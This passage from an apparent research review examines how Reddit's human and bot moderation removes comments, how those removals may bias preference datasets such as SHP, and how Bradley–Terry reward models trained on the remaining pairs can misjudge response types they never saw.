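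The subreddits in the sample averaged a little over 700 comments a day. That works out to six or seven removal actions per 100 comments, fewer than two of them by humans. The human rate is close to the 1% from the streamed collection, which would make sense if the stream missed most bot removals.

Li and colleagues also checked how bot removals appear in Pushshift, the archive that Anthropic used for its 2021 data. Of the posts and comments that AutoModerator had removed, 93% were in the archive, but only as blank text or "[removed]". The bot had evidently removed them before Pushshift copied them, so a dataset built from Pushshift will contain the text of very few. An archive of this kind won't recover newcomers' answers that a bot has blocked.

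Outsiders have no practical way to discover approvals, bans and some other moderation actions. In the logs that Li and colleagues studied, these hidden actions made up between 9% and 94% of human moderators' work, depending on the subreddit, with a median of 43%. When a removed comment leaves a placeholder, the placeholder doesn't show whether a bot or a person removed the comment, or which rule it broke.

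A few people usually do most of the human moderation. Li and colleagues measured this in the 36 subreddits with at least ten human moderators, using an index that runs from 0, when everyone does the same amount, to 1, when one person does everything. The median was 0.74. In one large news subreddit, one moderator did 72% of the moderation work. The norms enforced in a subreddit may therefore largely reflect one volunteer's interpretation of them, which could be a source of unrecorded values in preference data.

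### Heavily filtered subreddits

Averages hide large differences between subreddits. Li and colleagues report that bots acted on none of the comments in some subreddits and on 45% in the most automated one. Yet they also report that AutoModerator made 0.90 removals per comment in a subreddit they call r/43_others, and conclude that it removed most of the comments there before humans screened them.

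These statements can't all be right. If bots acted on at most 45% of comments anywhere, they did not remove most of the comments in r/43_others. The two numbers could still both be correct if the 45% counts comments and the 0.90 counts actions, because a log can record several removals of one comment, such as when a bot removes it, a moderator approves it, and the bot removes it again after an edit. Since 0.90 is exactly twice 0.45, the log may contain two entries for each comment, though this isn't in the paper. The safest conclusion is that bots initially removed between slightly under half and nine tenths of the comments in r/43_others. Moderators then restored some of these, so fewer stayed down.

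Li and colleagues write that moderators in several other subreddits, like those in r/43_others, decide on much of what members submit. Size is a poor predictor of which subreddits these are. Li and colleagues found no link between a subreddit's number of subscribers and the human work per comment. *Bottom-up systems at scale* reports that removals grow with the number of active users to the power 1.18, and comments to the power 1.12. A subreddit with ten times as many users would therefore have about 15% more removals per comment (10^(1.18 − 1.12) ≈ 1.15), which is a small difference compared with the range from 0% to 45%.

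Topic seems to matter more. After adjusting for size, *Bottom-up systems at scale* finds that subreddits about news, politics and history are moderated most intensely and rely more on removals and bots than on discussion between members. Gardening subreddits are among the least intensely moderated. Events matter too. *A Longitudinal Study of Italian and French Reddit Conversations* (2024) followed r/italy and r/france around the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Moderators usually removed 2% to 4% of a day's comments, but in r/italy the share passed 10% on the day of the invasion. In r/france it peaked in April, around the French election.

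### Removal rates in 2025 and 2026

Reddit publishes totals for the whole site twice a year. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright, reports that users shared over 2 billion posts and comments in the first half of 2025 and that moderators and Reddit's staff removed more than 158 million pieces of content, or almost 8%. In the second half, users shared over 2.2 billion, and moderators and staff removed more than 150 million, or about 7%. These totals combine posts with comments and include spam, so the removal rate for comments in an ordinary discussion could be much lower.

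| Where and when | What the figure counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 large subreddits, 2016–2017 | Comments removed within a day, without replies to other removed comments | about 1% | Calculated from Chandrasekharan and Gilbert and Park and colleagues |
| 126 subreddits, around 2020 | Removal actions per 100 comments, including repeats | 6 to 7 | Calculated from Li and colleagues |
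| r/france and r/italy, around 2022 | Share of each day's comments | usually 2–4% | *A Longitudinal Study of Italian and French Reddit Conversations* |
| All of Reddit, first half of 2025 | Posts and comments, including spam | almost 8% | TorrentFreak |

These rates don't establish a trend, because each study counted different things in different places.

Reddit removed 258,855 items after complaints from rightsholders in the first half of 2026, according to the company report described in Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. That is under 0.2% of the total that moderators and staff removed in either half of 2025. Copyright can therefore explain very little of what is missing from forum data.

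The effect of Reddit's updated AI systems also looks small so far. *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts it at about 25,000 spam posts and comments stopped each day, compared with an average of some 870,000 removals a day in the first half of 2025. Hutchinson reported that the Rules Hub was still in testing in August 2026, so it is too new to have affected the rates in the table.

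*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides better recent evidence on the reasons for removals. It uses the messages that moderators and bots post to explain removals, covering 11.8 million moderation events in 61,261 subreddits from 2021 through 2025. The leading reasons were low karma, unverified accounts and new accounts, none of which concerns what the person wrote. But the method can't detect removals without an explanation, and Reddit's total for a single half-year is more than ten times as large as this five-year collection. Bots can also post an explanation automatically for every removal, so the study probably overstates how common removals under account rules are. It still shows that these rules take down a great deal of content, some of which readers might have found useful.

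### The subreddits in SHP

None of these studies gives a removal rate for any of SHP's 18 subreddits. For two of them there is partial evidence.

Park and colleagues found that only 0.90% of surviving comments in r/AskHistorians broke a macro norm, compared with 14.46% in r/politics. The low rate fits the subreddit's reputation for strict moderation, but it doesn't show how much moderators removed. Comments there might also be civil because people who discuss history rarely use slurs. r/AskHistorians was among the 100 subreddits in Chandrasekharan and Gilbert's collection, each of which had at least 5,616 removals in ten months. Its removal rate can't be calculated without the number of comments people posted there.

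The other is r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports that the subreddit's moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, or about 19 a day. It doesn't give the total number of comments. Moderators may remove a comment for being rude or, unlike in most other subreddits, for failing to challenge the original post. SHP uses only direct replies to a post, so its pairs from r/changemyview will contain few answers that agree with the poster, however good those answers were.

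SHP's largest sources, askengineers, askculinary and askbaking, probably have relatively few violations. Park and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for the number of moderators per comment, the violation rate in subreddits about hobbies and occupations is about 13% of that in general-interest subreddits. Moderators of a baking forum may therefore have little abuse to remove. If so, the data is civil more because of the topic and the members than because of moderation, which weakens the view that moderators make the data good. That view fits r/AskHistorians better, because moderators there also enforce a standard for answers.

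Moderators don't remove comments at random, so a subreddit can lose nearly all of one kind of answer while its overall removal rate stays low, as the rule in r/changemyview shows. The average rates alone suggest that moderation has only a minor influence. If removals were random, the share of possible pairs lost would be one minus the square of the share of comments that survive. A removal rate of 1% would eliminate 2% of the pairs, and a rate of 8% would eliminate 15%. Including more threads would easily make up for such losses. But in a heavily filtered subreddit where 45% of comments stayed removed, 70% of the possible pairs would be gone.

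Even filtering on that scale in r/AskHistorians would directly affect little of SHP, because so few of the pairs come from that subreddit, though heavy removal may be one reason there are so few. The number of answers that moderators remove in r/askengineers, r/askculinary and r/askbaking matters much more for SHP as a whole, as does whether they remove them because they are spam, come from a new account or break a rule about what counts as a proper answer.

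## Whether removals follow viewpoint, and what people stop posting

Researchers have looked for viewpoint bias in moderation mostly in political discussion, where they can sort people into sides. They disagree about how much exists, partly because they define bias differently. Moderation may also change what people post, since they may post less after a removal or keep quiet because they expect one.

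### Evidence that moderators favor their own side

The largest study of political bias on Reddit is *Politically Biased Moderation Drives Echo Chamber Formation*, by Huang, Choi and Wan (2024). According to the abstract, reproduced in mesazona's *New Analysis* (2024), they collected removed comments from 1.2 million users and estimated political leanings using automated text analysis and network analysis. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose political orientation differed from their own. Dataconomy (2024) reports that the full sample contained more than 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 (staunchly Republican) to 100 (staunchly Democratic), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62.

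Moderators as a group therefore lean only slightly further left than users. The bias that Huang and colleagues describe depends on how far a comment's politics are from those of the subreddit's moderators. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), Huang says that the team studied over a hundred local subreddits and that biased removal "is not limited to any one side".

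"Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a sample this large, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. A comment's politics can also be hard to separate from its tone, because people who feel outnumbered may write more angrily.

Experiments can be designed to separate the effect of a comment's politics from the effect of its tone. *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, by Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues, reports three experiments. In one, 540 people read 28 comments about abortion and recommended which ones a forum should remove. Half the comments were pro-choice and half pro-life, with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive comments on each side. Participants recommended removing 32.4% of the comments that opposed their own position and 20.6% of those that supported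 it. The gap was smaller in an earlier experiment with 223 people (25.6% against 20.4%), but the researchers had not matched the two sides' comments for offensiveness beforehand.

Offensiveness affected removals much more than opinion did. In the larger experiment, participants removed 47% of offensive comments and only 6% of inoffensive ones. The bias against opposing views also extended to inoffensive comments, particularly among participants who agreed with statements such as "I am one with the pro-life/pro-choice position". For each standard deviation increase in participants' scores on this measure, the gap in removal rates between opposing and supporting comments grew by about two percentage points for inoffensive comments and four for offensive ones.

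The third experiment was about gun rights and used two versions of each comment, one with insults and one without. One polite comment, quoted in the magazine Nautilus, urges people to defend the right to bear arms "through communication and coordinated action". Across all three experiments, participants removed more of the comments that opposed their cause. But they were not experienced moderators and had no detailed rules or colleagues to consult, and the researchers chose the topics because they divide people.

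Moderators working under written rules seem to show less bias. In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues studied a debate group on Ravelry, a social network for knitters and other fiber artists. Moderators there usually cross out the offending text and give a reason, so the researchers could still read it. They collected 350,376 posts from about ten years and used readers' "agree" and "disagree" tags to identify users with minority views. Among posts with similar amounts of risky behavior, moderators acted more often against minority-view users, but the effect was small. The group also bars moderators from debating in threads they moderate, which removes the temptation to moderate their own opponents.

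Most of the Ravelry users whom moderators had sanctioned accepted that they had broken a rule, but complained that similar posts by other people stayed up. Biased enforcement is plausible on Reddit too, because moderators there leave up most violations, even of widely shared norms. They could favor one side by choosing which violations to act on, even if the rule itself is reasonable.

*The Gray Area* (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits and found that moderators disagreed about one case in seven. A moderator's opinions can more easily affect the outcome in these cases, but they could also affect undisputed ones, since moderators who share an outlook may agree on a biased removal.

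### Two tests of bias

The best-known evidence against political bias in moderation comes from YouTube. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) studied 84,068 comments on 258 videos, using a collection from January 2018. When they checked the videos again in June, about 3.2% of the comments had disappeared. They could not tell whether YouTube, the video's uploader or the commenter had taken a comment down, so their figures include comments that people deleted themselves.

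The researchers classified each video by the website linked to its channel, using data on how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared that site on Twitter. They did not classify the comments, so an angry left-wing comment under a right-wing video counted toward the right-leaning group.

Comments on right-leaning videos disappeared more often than those on left-leaning ones. Jiang and colleagues then controlled for each video's views, likes and dislikes, and for eight kinds of vocabulary, including swearing and hate speech. To compare otherwise similar comments, they used propensity scores, which estimate from these features how likely a comment is to belong to one group. After this adjustment, they found no significant difference between left and right. Comments on videos from ideologically extreme channels were still about 50% more likely to disappear than those on videos from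 centrist channels. Comments on true videos were about 60% less likely to disappear than those on false ones.

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson distinguish two tests of bias in a second paper, *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (2020). Moderation passes the test of independence if each political side loses the same share of its comments. It passes the test of separation if each side loses the same share among comments that are alike in some relevant respect, such as whether they contain hate speech.

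Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning videos each receive 1,000 comments, and moderators remove 20% of hateful comments and 1% of all others, whatever the video:

| | Left-leaning videos | Right-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 20 of 100 removed (20%) | 60 of 300 removed (20%) |
| Other comments | 9 of 900 removed (1%) | 7 of 700 removed (1%) |
| All comments | 29 of 1,000 removed (2.9%) | 67 of 1,000 removed (6.7%) |

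Moderators remove comments on right-leaning videos more than twice as often as comments on left-leaning ones, so these removals fail the fairness criterion called independence, which requires equal removal rates on both sides. They meet a second criterion, separation, because moderators remove hateful comments at similar rates on both sides, and the same is true of comments that aren't hateful.

Removals can also satisfy independence while treating the same kind of comment differently. If moderators removed only 5% of the hateful comments on right-leaning videos and 2% of the other comments there, they would remove 15 + 14 = 29 comments. Left-leaning and right-leaning videos would then each lose 2.9% of their comments, which satisfies independence. But a hateful comment would be four times as likely to be removed from a left-leaning video, and an ordinary comment twice as likely to be removed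 from a right-leaning one.

Separation also depends on who decides what counts as hateful. Suppose 200 of the table's 300 hateful comments on right-leaning videos contain a word that one side considers a slur and the other an ordinary description. A researcher who doesn't count the word as hateful will move those 200 comments, 40 of which moderators removed, into the other category. That category now has 47 removals out of 900 on right-leaning videos, or 5.2%, compared with 1% on left-leaning ones, so the same removals now fail separation.

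Jiang and colleagues control for variables they call "justifiable", which in the 2020 paper include hate speech and extremeness. Most people would accept hate speech as a reason for removal, but extremeness is more debatable because an extreme opinion is still an opinion. A study that controls for extremeness can show that moderators treat left and right alike, but not that they treat unusual and conventional opinions alike.

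Raw removal rates can also mislead when two kinds of content appear in different places. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) found that, within the same subreddit, Reddit moderators were very slightly more likely to intervene under links to unreliable news sites than under links to reliable ones. The gap was much larger in r/bicycling, where moderators removed 19.35% of comments under unreliable links and 2.01% under reliable ones. But across all the subreddits studied, moderators removed an average of 2.00% of comments under unreliable links and 2.82% under reliable ones, because some subreddits that host many unreliable links remove very little.

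*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that Facebook's removals around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 fell disproportionately on right-leaning pages. But across the political spectrum, sources known for misinformation lost a larger share of their engagement than other sources did. Whether the imbalance counts as political bias depends on whether misinformation is a fair reason for removal.

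Separation shows whether moderators applied a standard evenly, which matters for judging the moderators. Someone building a preference dataset will find independence more useful, because it shows whether one group's comments are more likely to be missing. In the table, the moderators are even-handed, but the surviving comments still underrepresent one side. A dataset builder may be happy with that if the missing comments are hateful, but less so if many were removed only for containing the disputed word.

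### What authors do after a removal

Moderation can also change what people write next. Huang and colleagues found that users who had a comment removed later posted less political content in the same subreddit than similar users who had not. If moderators are also more likely to remove comments that oppose their own views, the remaining comments will include less from that side than its users would otherwise have written.

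Srinivasan and colleagues studied the effects of removal in r/changemyview, where moderators can temporarily ban users after a third removal within six months. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether a removal improves someone's behavior, because a person who writes one rude comment on a bad evening may calm down anyway. The researchers therefore used the delay, often several hours, before moderators reach a comment. Some users keep posting during that time, after breaking a rule but before anyone has corrected them, so the researchers could separate the effect of the removal from that of having written a bad comment.

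Srinivasan and colleagues found that removing comments reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but they found no evidence that it made commenters less toxic, more persuasive or more active. Their method only works for people who post often enough to comment again before a comment is removed, so it provides little evidence about newcomers.

In their 2026 study of removal messages, Zhou and colleagues looked at a much wider range of subreddits. They estimated the chance that each user had withdrawn after a removal from how far the user's posting fell. They assigned a 50% chance of self-censorship to a user whose posting dropped to about 16% of its earlier level, because only about 5% of Reddit users have a steeper drop in an ordinary month.

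People withdrew least after a message from a bot, more after one from an individual moderator, and most after one from a shared moderator-team account. They were also most likely to keep posting within the rules after a bot's message. Since bots carry out most comment removals, the most common kind of removal may be the least discouraging. But moderators may use the team account for more serious cases, and people can stop posting for reasons unrelated to moderation. For example, someone who came only to ask a single question would look the same as someone the removal had silenced.

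### Opinions that people keep to themselves

People may also stay silent even if they have never had a comment removed. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) surveyed members of political subreddits about 11 topics, including abortion and affirmative action. The final analysis used 439 responses from 58 people in 12 subreddits. Participants said which opinion they held, whether they thought most members shared it, and how likely they were to post it. The researchers excluded opinions that participants thought a subreddit shouldn't allow.

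Participants were likely to post only 27.9% of the opinions they believed were in the minority, compared with about half of those they believed the majority shared. (The paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8% for the majority opinions. The two add up to 100%, so one is probably the share that people would not post.)

In the survey, people's willingness to post minority opinions fell by about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in a subreddit's removal rate, while their willingness to post majority opinions hardly changed. The researchers had expected active moderation to help, because removing abuse should make people less afraid of attack, and because earlier work had found that users were more willing to take part in a moderated political forum than in an unmoderated one.

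Zhao and colleagues suggest that people in strict subreddits may fear losing their own comments, or that strict moderators may be more ideological. With only 12 subreddits, other differences between them could easily explain the result. The removal rate also covered posts that open a thread, not comments, and participants predicted what they would do in an imagined situation. The survey is reasonable evidence against assuming that moderation draws out minority opinions, but weak evidence that it silences them.

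People were more willing to vote than to write. They were likely to upvote 65.4% of minority opinions if somebody else posted them, including more than half of those they wouldn't post themselves. An opinion can therefore have supporters who would upvote it but can't because nobody has posted it. The removal rate had no clear connection with people's willingness to upvote.

Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, use a mathematical model to show how moderation could cause this silence even if moderators ignored opinions altogether. People in the model belong to a majority or a minority group, and each of them writes either toxic or civil posts. A reader's reaction to a post is

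U = α·H + (1 − α)·V + ε

H is −1 if the author belongs to the other group and 0 otherwise. V is −1 if the post is toxic and 0 otherwise. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much readers care about the author's side compared with toxicity, and ε is a random number between −1 and 1 that represents personal taste. Readers like a post if U is at least 0 and dislike it if U is at or below a negative threshold.

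Suppose α is 0.6, the threshold for a dislike is −0.5, and 70 of every 100 readers belong to the majority. A reader on the author's own side has a 50% chance of liking a civil post and a 25% chance of disliking it. For a reader on the other side, the chances are 20% and 55%. Per 100 readers, a civil post by a majority author gets 41 likes and 34 dislikes, while an equally civil post by a minority author gets 29 likes and 46 dislikes.

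Now moderators remove every toxic post, and readers spend the time they save reading civil ones. If this doubles each civil post's audience to 200, the majority author's lead of 7 likes becomes 14, and the minority author's deficit of 17 becomes 34. Authors in the model care about these reactions, so the majority author has more reason to post and the minority author has less. The minority author may stop posting even though moderators removed no civil posts.

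Bao and Liu's argument is theoretical and requires both unequal groups and readers who dislike posts because of the author's side. If α is 0, civil authors from both groups receive the same reactions, and a larger audience no longer hurts the minority.

### What users wrote after Reddit's 2020 bans

On June 29, 2020, Reddit banned around 2,000 subreddits for hateful content but let their members keep their accounts. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) tracked what those members wrote elsewhere. They identified 112 of the larger banned subreddits and about 189,000 people who had commented in them between January and March. They then compared changes in these people's comments after the ban with changes in other users' comments over the same months.

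The former members' comments in other subreddits contained about 20% fewer slurs than they otherwise would have. The drop also appeared when the researchers compared people within the same discussions, so moving to politer places does not fully explain it. Former members of right-wing subreddits accounted for most of the drop. Comments did not get shorter or attract fewer replies.

The most active former members also posted 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit, mainly because of people from left-wing subreddits. Bao and Liu cite earlier research on the same bans in which most former members, especially the less toxic ones, posted less or stopped. Both can be true, since heavy users may find new forums while occasional ones leave. Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted only comments outside the banned subreddits, so their results leave out the activity lost when those forums closed.

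A narrower rule can also affect content it doesn't cover. Gopal, Hojati and Patterson (2025), in *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way*, studied a subreddit that stopped its users from altering the headlines of news articles they shared. The headlines became less negative, and over time so did other things those users posted.

### Which effects could reach question-and-answer data

Political bias in moderation can extend beyond political forums. Huang and colleagues found it in local subreddits, and *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimates that 49% of Reddit's political comments appear in subreddits where less than a quarter of the comments are political, though most of these subreddits contain very little politics. SHP's largest sources are forums on engineering, cooking and baking, where moderators will seldom know how a commenter votes. Political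 bias is more likely to affect answers about recent history in r/AskHistorians or arguments in r/changemyview.

According to Srinivasan and colleagues, moderators in r/changemyview don't remove comments for their topic or opinion if the comments follow the rules. Zhao and colleagues found that moderators there removed 41.5% of posts in 2022 and 2023, the highest share among the 12 subreddits they studied. When moderators remove a post, a dataset loses the prompt and every comparison between the answers under it. If they remove some kinds of opinion more often than others, whole debates will be missing from the data.

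Members of a baking or engineering forum may also disagree, for instance about whether a traditional way of preserving food is safe. Moderators could remove one side's advice as dangerous, and whether that is bias would depend on whether it is fair to control for danger, as with extremeness on YouTube. We can't tell from the studies of political bias how often this happens. Bao and Liu's mechanism could also operate on these forums, but only if readers vote against people because of which side they are on, which seems less likely in a disagreement about bread than in one about abortion.

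The fall in slurs after the 2020 bans probably had little effect on SHP, because slurs are rare in answers to practical questions. But it shows that Reddit's action against one forum can change what people write in another, so the moderation history of SHP's 18 subreddits would not cover everything that shaped their comments.

Discouragement after a removal seems the most likely of these effects to reach ordinary questions and answers, because it can happen without political disagreement. An engineer whose first answer is removed because her account is new may not write a second. The same could happen to people who use a temporary account to talk about an illness or a dispute at work. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* found that, after controlling for other factors, the odds of removal were 71.5% higher for content from such accounts. If these people stop posting, a dataset will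 contain fewer answers from newcomers and from people with private experience of a problem. Moderation logs and archives can't show how many answers they would have written.

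## How missing responses change a learned reward

Developers use a reward model to score responses outside its training data, including kinds that moderators removed before anyone could compare them. How much the removals distort those scores depends on what the model can learn from the remaining pairs and how it scores responses those pairs don't cover.

### What training recovers from compared pairs

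Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons themselves, without assuming that every response has a true score. They define the preference for response A over response B as A's share of the comparisons between the two:

preference for A over B = A's wins over B / (A's wins over B + B's wins over A)

If a dataset never compares A with B, the fraction of comparisons between them that favor A is 0/0. The dataset then has no information about whether people prefer A or B, which is different from an even split.

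How often a dataset compares each pair, whichever response wins, is its comparison distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training minimizes an error weighted by this distribution:

average penalty = a fixed minimum + the weighted average gap between actual and predicted preferences

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's actual preference rate and the model's prediction, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose people prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, but a model scores them equally and so predicts 50%. Its penalty for this pair is 0.693, of which 0.611 is unavoidable because people disagree, and training can remove the remaining 0.082. The total weights each pair's gap by the pair's share of the dataset, so a pair that never occurs adds nothing, however wrong the model's prediction is. The guarantee that training recovers people's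 preferences therefore covers only the pairs that the dataset compares.

Most possible pairs are missing from any preference dataset, with or without moderation. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with a chatbot leaderboard that used over 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. (SHP can use a comment several times, but only against other comments under the same post.) Scoring each response separately would also be useless for new text. Reward models instead calculate a score from features of the text, so they can apply what they learn from one response to similar ones. Removals can affect the learned reward by changing which features appear in the pairs and which appear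 together.

### Why removals don't reverse the remaining preferences

Pukdee and colleagues do not discuss moderation. The rest of the argument applies their definitions to removed comments, and the numbers in the forum examples are invented.

Let s(x,y) be the chance that response y to prompt x survives moderation. Suppose moderators judge each comment separately, and their decision doesn't depend on which comment wins the vote. A pair stays in the data only if both of its responses survive, so its frequency is multiplied by s(x,A) × s(x,B). This factor applies equally to A's wins and B's wins, and it cancels:

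s(x,A) s(x,B) × A's wins / [s(x,A) s(x,B) × (A's wins + B's wins)] = A's wins / (A's wins + B's wins)

For example, jokes might win 700 of 1,000 comparisons with sourced answers. If moderators leave up 20% of the jokes and 50% of the answers, about 100 comparisons remain, and jokes win about 70 of them. Jokes still win 70% of the time, even though moderators removed far more jokes than answers.

The two removals don't have to be independent. If moderators clear whole threads, one comment's removal makes the other's more likely, so the chance that both survive is no longer the product of their individual chances. That chance still cancels out as long as it is the same whichever comment wins.

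Another result from Pukdee and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If a dataset draws its winners and losers independently from two pools, a response's Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. A kind of comment that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Removing half of these comments halves their number in both pools, so the ratio of the two numbers stays at three. The pools shrink by different amounts, but this adds the same constant to every score and changes no prediction.

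This cancellation counts against a simple version of the objection about values. Removing most comments of one kind does not by itself teach a reward model that such comments lose comparisons. The cancellation is most reassuring about rules on new accounts and low karma, provided newcomers' answers resemble those of established members, because the model can then learn from the remaining answers what it would have learned from the removed ones.

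### How much evidence is lost

Removals still reduce the evidence about some kinds of comment much more than about others. Suppose 10% of comments are insults and moderators remove 90% of them. Only pairs with exactly one insult show how insults compare with other comments. Before removal, these make up 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of all pairs. Afterwards, only one in every 91 comments is an insult, and the share falls to 2 × (1/91) × (90/91), or 2.2%.

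In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 2.2% is still about 2,200 pairs, which may be plenty. If a kind of comment makes up one in a thousand comments, the same removal rate would reduce the useful pairs from about 200 to 20.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scoring rules a model could learn, they divide the rules' disagreement on the training pairs by their disagreement on the responses developers want to score. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is near zero, two rules can almost agree in training and still give very different scores later. The researchers prove an upper limit on the model's error that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

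If a dataset compares three responses, each with its own score, and every pair appears equally often, the formula gives a connectivity of 3. If moderators remove 90% of the copies of one response, connectivity falls to 0.75 and the limit on the error becomes four times as high. Having fewer pairs raises the limit further. If moderators remove every copy, connectivity is zero and there is no limit. In the paper's experiments with artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

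The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, including SHP, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons between responses to instructions. The model trained on SHP agreed with 78.4% of the test labels. Models trained on two datasets with more emphasis on safety agreed with 74.0% and 74.8%, and one trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs agreed with 82.2%.

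SHP also had the highest connectivity to the test pairs. This figure needs more caution than the accuracies, because the measure should equal 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's own training pairs scored only about 0.0009. Sampling error may explain part of the difference. Still, the pairs left after moderation in SHP's 18 subreddits prepared a model fairly well for ordinary questions. The test provides little information about how the model would score an insult or an answer that breaks a subreddit's rules.

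### Responses that disappear completely

The cancellation requires s to be greater than zero. If moderators remove every comment of some kind, the remaining pairs contain no preferences about that kind, so the model has to extrapolate.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, discuss this problem using positivity, an assumption from research on cause and effect that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing in the data. No text dataset can meet this requirement, so they also consider a weaker one, that every combination of the features that matter to people has some chance of appearing. Data from a forum that removes all insults fails even the weaker requirement.

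Suppose wit adds 1 to a response's true reward and an insult subtracts 3. A witty insult then scores −2 and a plain answer scores 0, so the insult has a 12% chance of being preferred to the plain answer. Now suppose moderators remove every insult. The model's weight for insults no longer affects any prediction in training, so every weight fits the data equally well. If the weight starts at 0, training leaves it there. The model still learns from harmless jokes that wit is worth 1, so it gives the witty insult a score of 1 and a 73% chance of being preferred to the plain answer.

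The error can also make a weight too low. If readers value first-hand accounts but a subreddit bans them, a weight of 0 for such accounts understates their value.

A wrong score does little harm if the model in training never produces that kind of response. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the more strongly developers optimize a model against a reward model, the more it may produce responses unlike the labeled ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result of this training:

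new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model originally writes a witty insult once in 1,000 responses and a plain answer otherwise. With the mistaken score of 1, the insult's share rises to 0.27% if β is 1 and to about 13% if β is 5. With the true score of −2 and a β of 5, the insult would almost never appear.

Reward models have trouble with unfamiliar text for many reasons besides moderation. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that they often fail on responses that differ in length or structure from their training data. In one experiment it describes, some reward models lost up to 7% of their accuracy on responses from a different language model. A reward model trained on forum votes has this problem even without moderation, because it learns from human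 comments but scores a language model's responses. Removing comments adds to a mismatch that is already large, which supports the view that moderation is a minor influence.

Moderators are unlikely to remove every insult in most large subreddits, where they leave up the great majority of violations. Complete removal is more plausible where a bot enforces a narrow local rule, such as a ban on certain links. SHP pools 18 subreddits, so a kind of comment that one of them bans may survive in another. The reward model then learns to score that kind of comment from the other forum's votes. If users of a baking forum upvote jokes and moderators of a history forum remove them, the model may learn to reward jokes in answers about history.

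### When one feature stands in for another

The model in the last example could distinguish an insult from a joke. A cruder model might detect only that both are informal, in which case it would have to give them the same score.

Suppose half of a forum's informal comments are jokes, which beat plain answers 70% of the time, and the other half are insults, which beat plain answers 10% of the time. The reward model has a single weight, for informality. Training sets this weight so that the predicted win rate for informal comments matches p, the average win rate of those that survive moderation. The weight is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)).

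| Insults removed | Informal comments' win rate | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | −0.41 |
| One tenth | 41.6% | −0.34 |
| Half | 50.0% | 0 |
| Nine tenths | 64.5% | +0.60 |
| All | 70.0% | +0.85 |

Readers' opinions of jokes and insults don't change between rows of this table, and neither does the win rate of each kind of comment. The model's score changes because it is an average over both kinds, and removals change how much each counts. A model with a separate weight for each kind would learn +0.85 for jokes and −2.20 for insults in every row except the last, where it would have no evidence about insults.

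Removing all the insults makes the crude model score jokes correctly but insults incorrectly. A developer whose model rarely writes insults might welcome that trade, which is consistent with the quality-control view. The size of the effect depends heavily on how thorough the moderators are. Removing a tenth of the insults, close to the share of violations that Park and colleagues estimated moderators removed in late 2020, hardly changes the weight.

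Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when two features tend to occur together. They used UltraFeedback responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels with a formula that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%. They trained the reward models on only the text and labels, varying the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. They then tested each model on new examples with the same correlation as its training data, and on examples with a negative correlation, where responses that were better on one quality tended to be worse on the other.

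| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes on held-out pairs from the same source, so a developer who tests a reward model only on those pairs would miss most of the problem. The correlation in all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so 0.6 is realistic.

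Moderation can create this kind of correlation. If moderators remove long answers without sources, most of the long answers that remain will have sources, and a model may learn to reward length. It may then give a high score to a long answer with no sources. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens on forums, since no moderator was involved.

Even a model with a separate score for every response can't always fit the preferences of a mixed group of readers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over readers' differing preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Under this rule, an option's rank can depend on which others are present.

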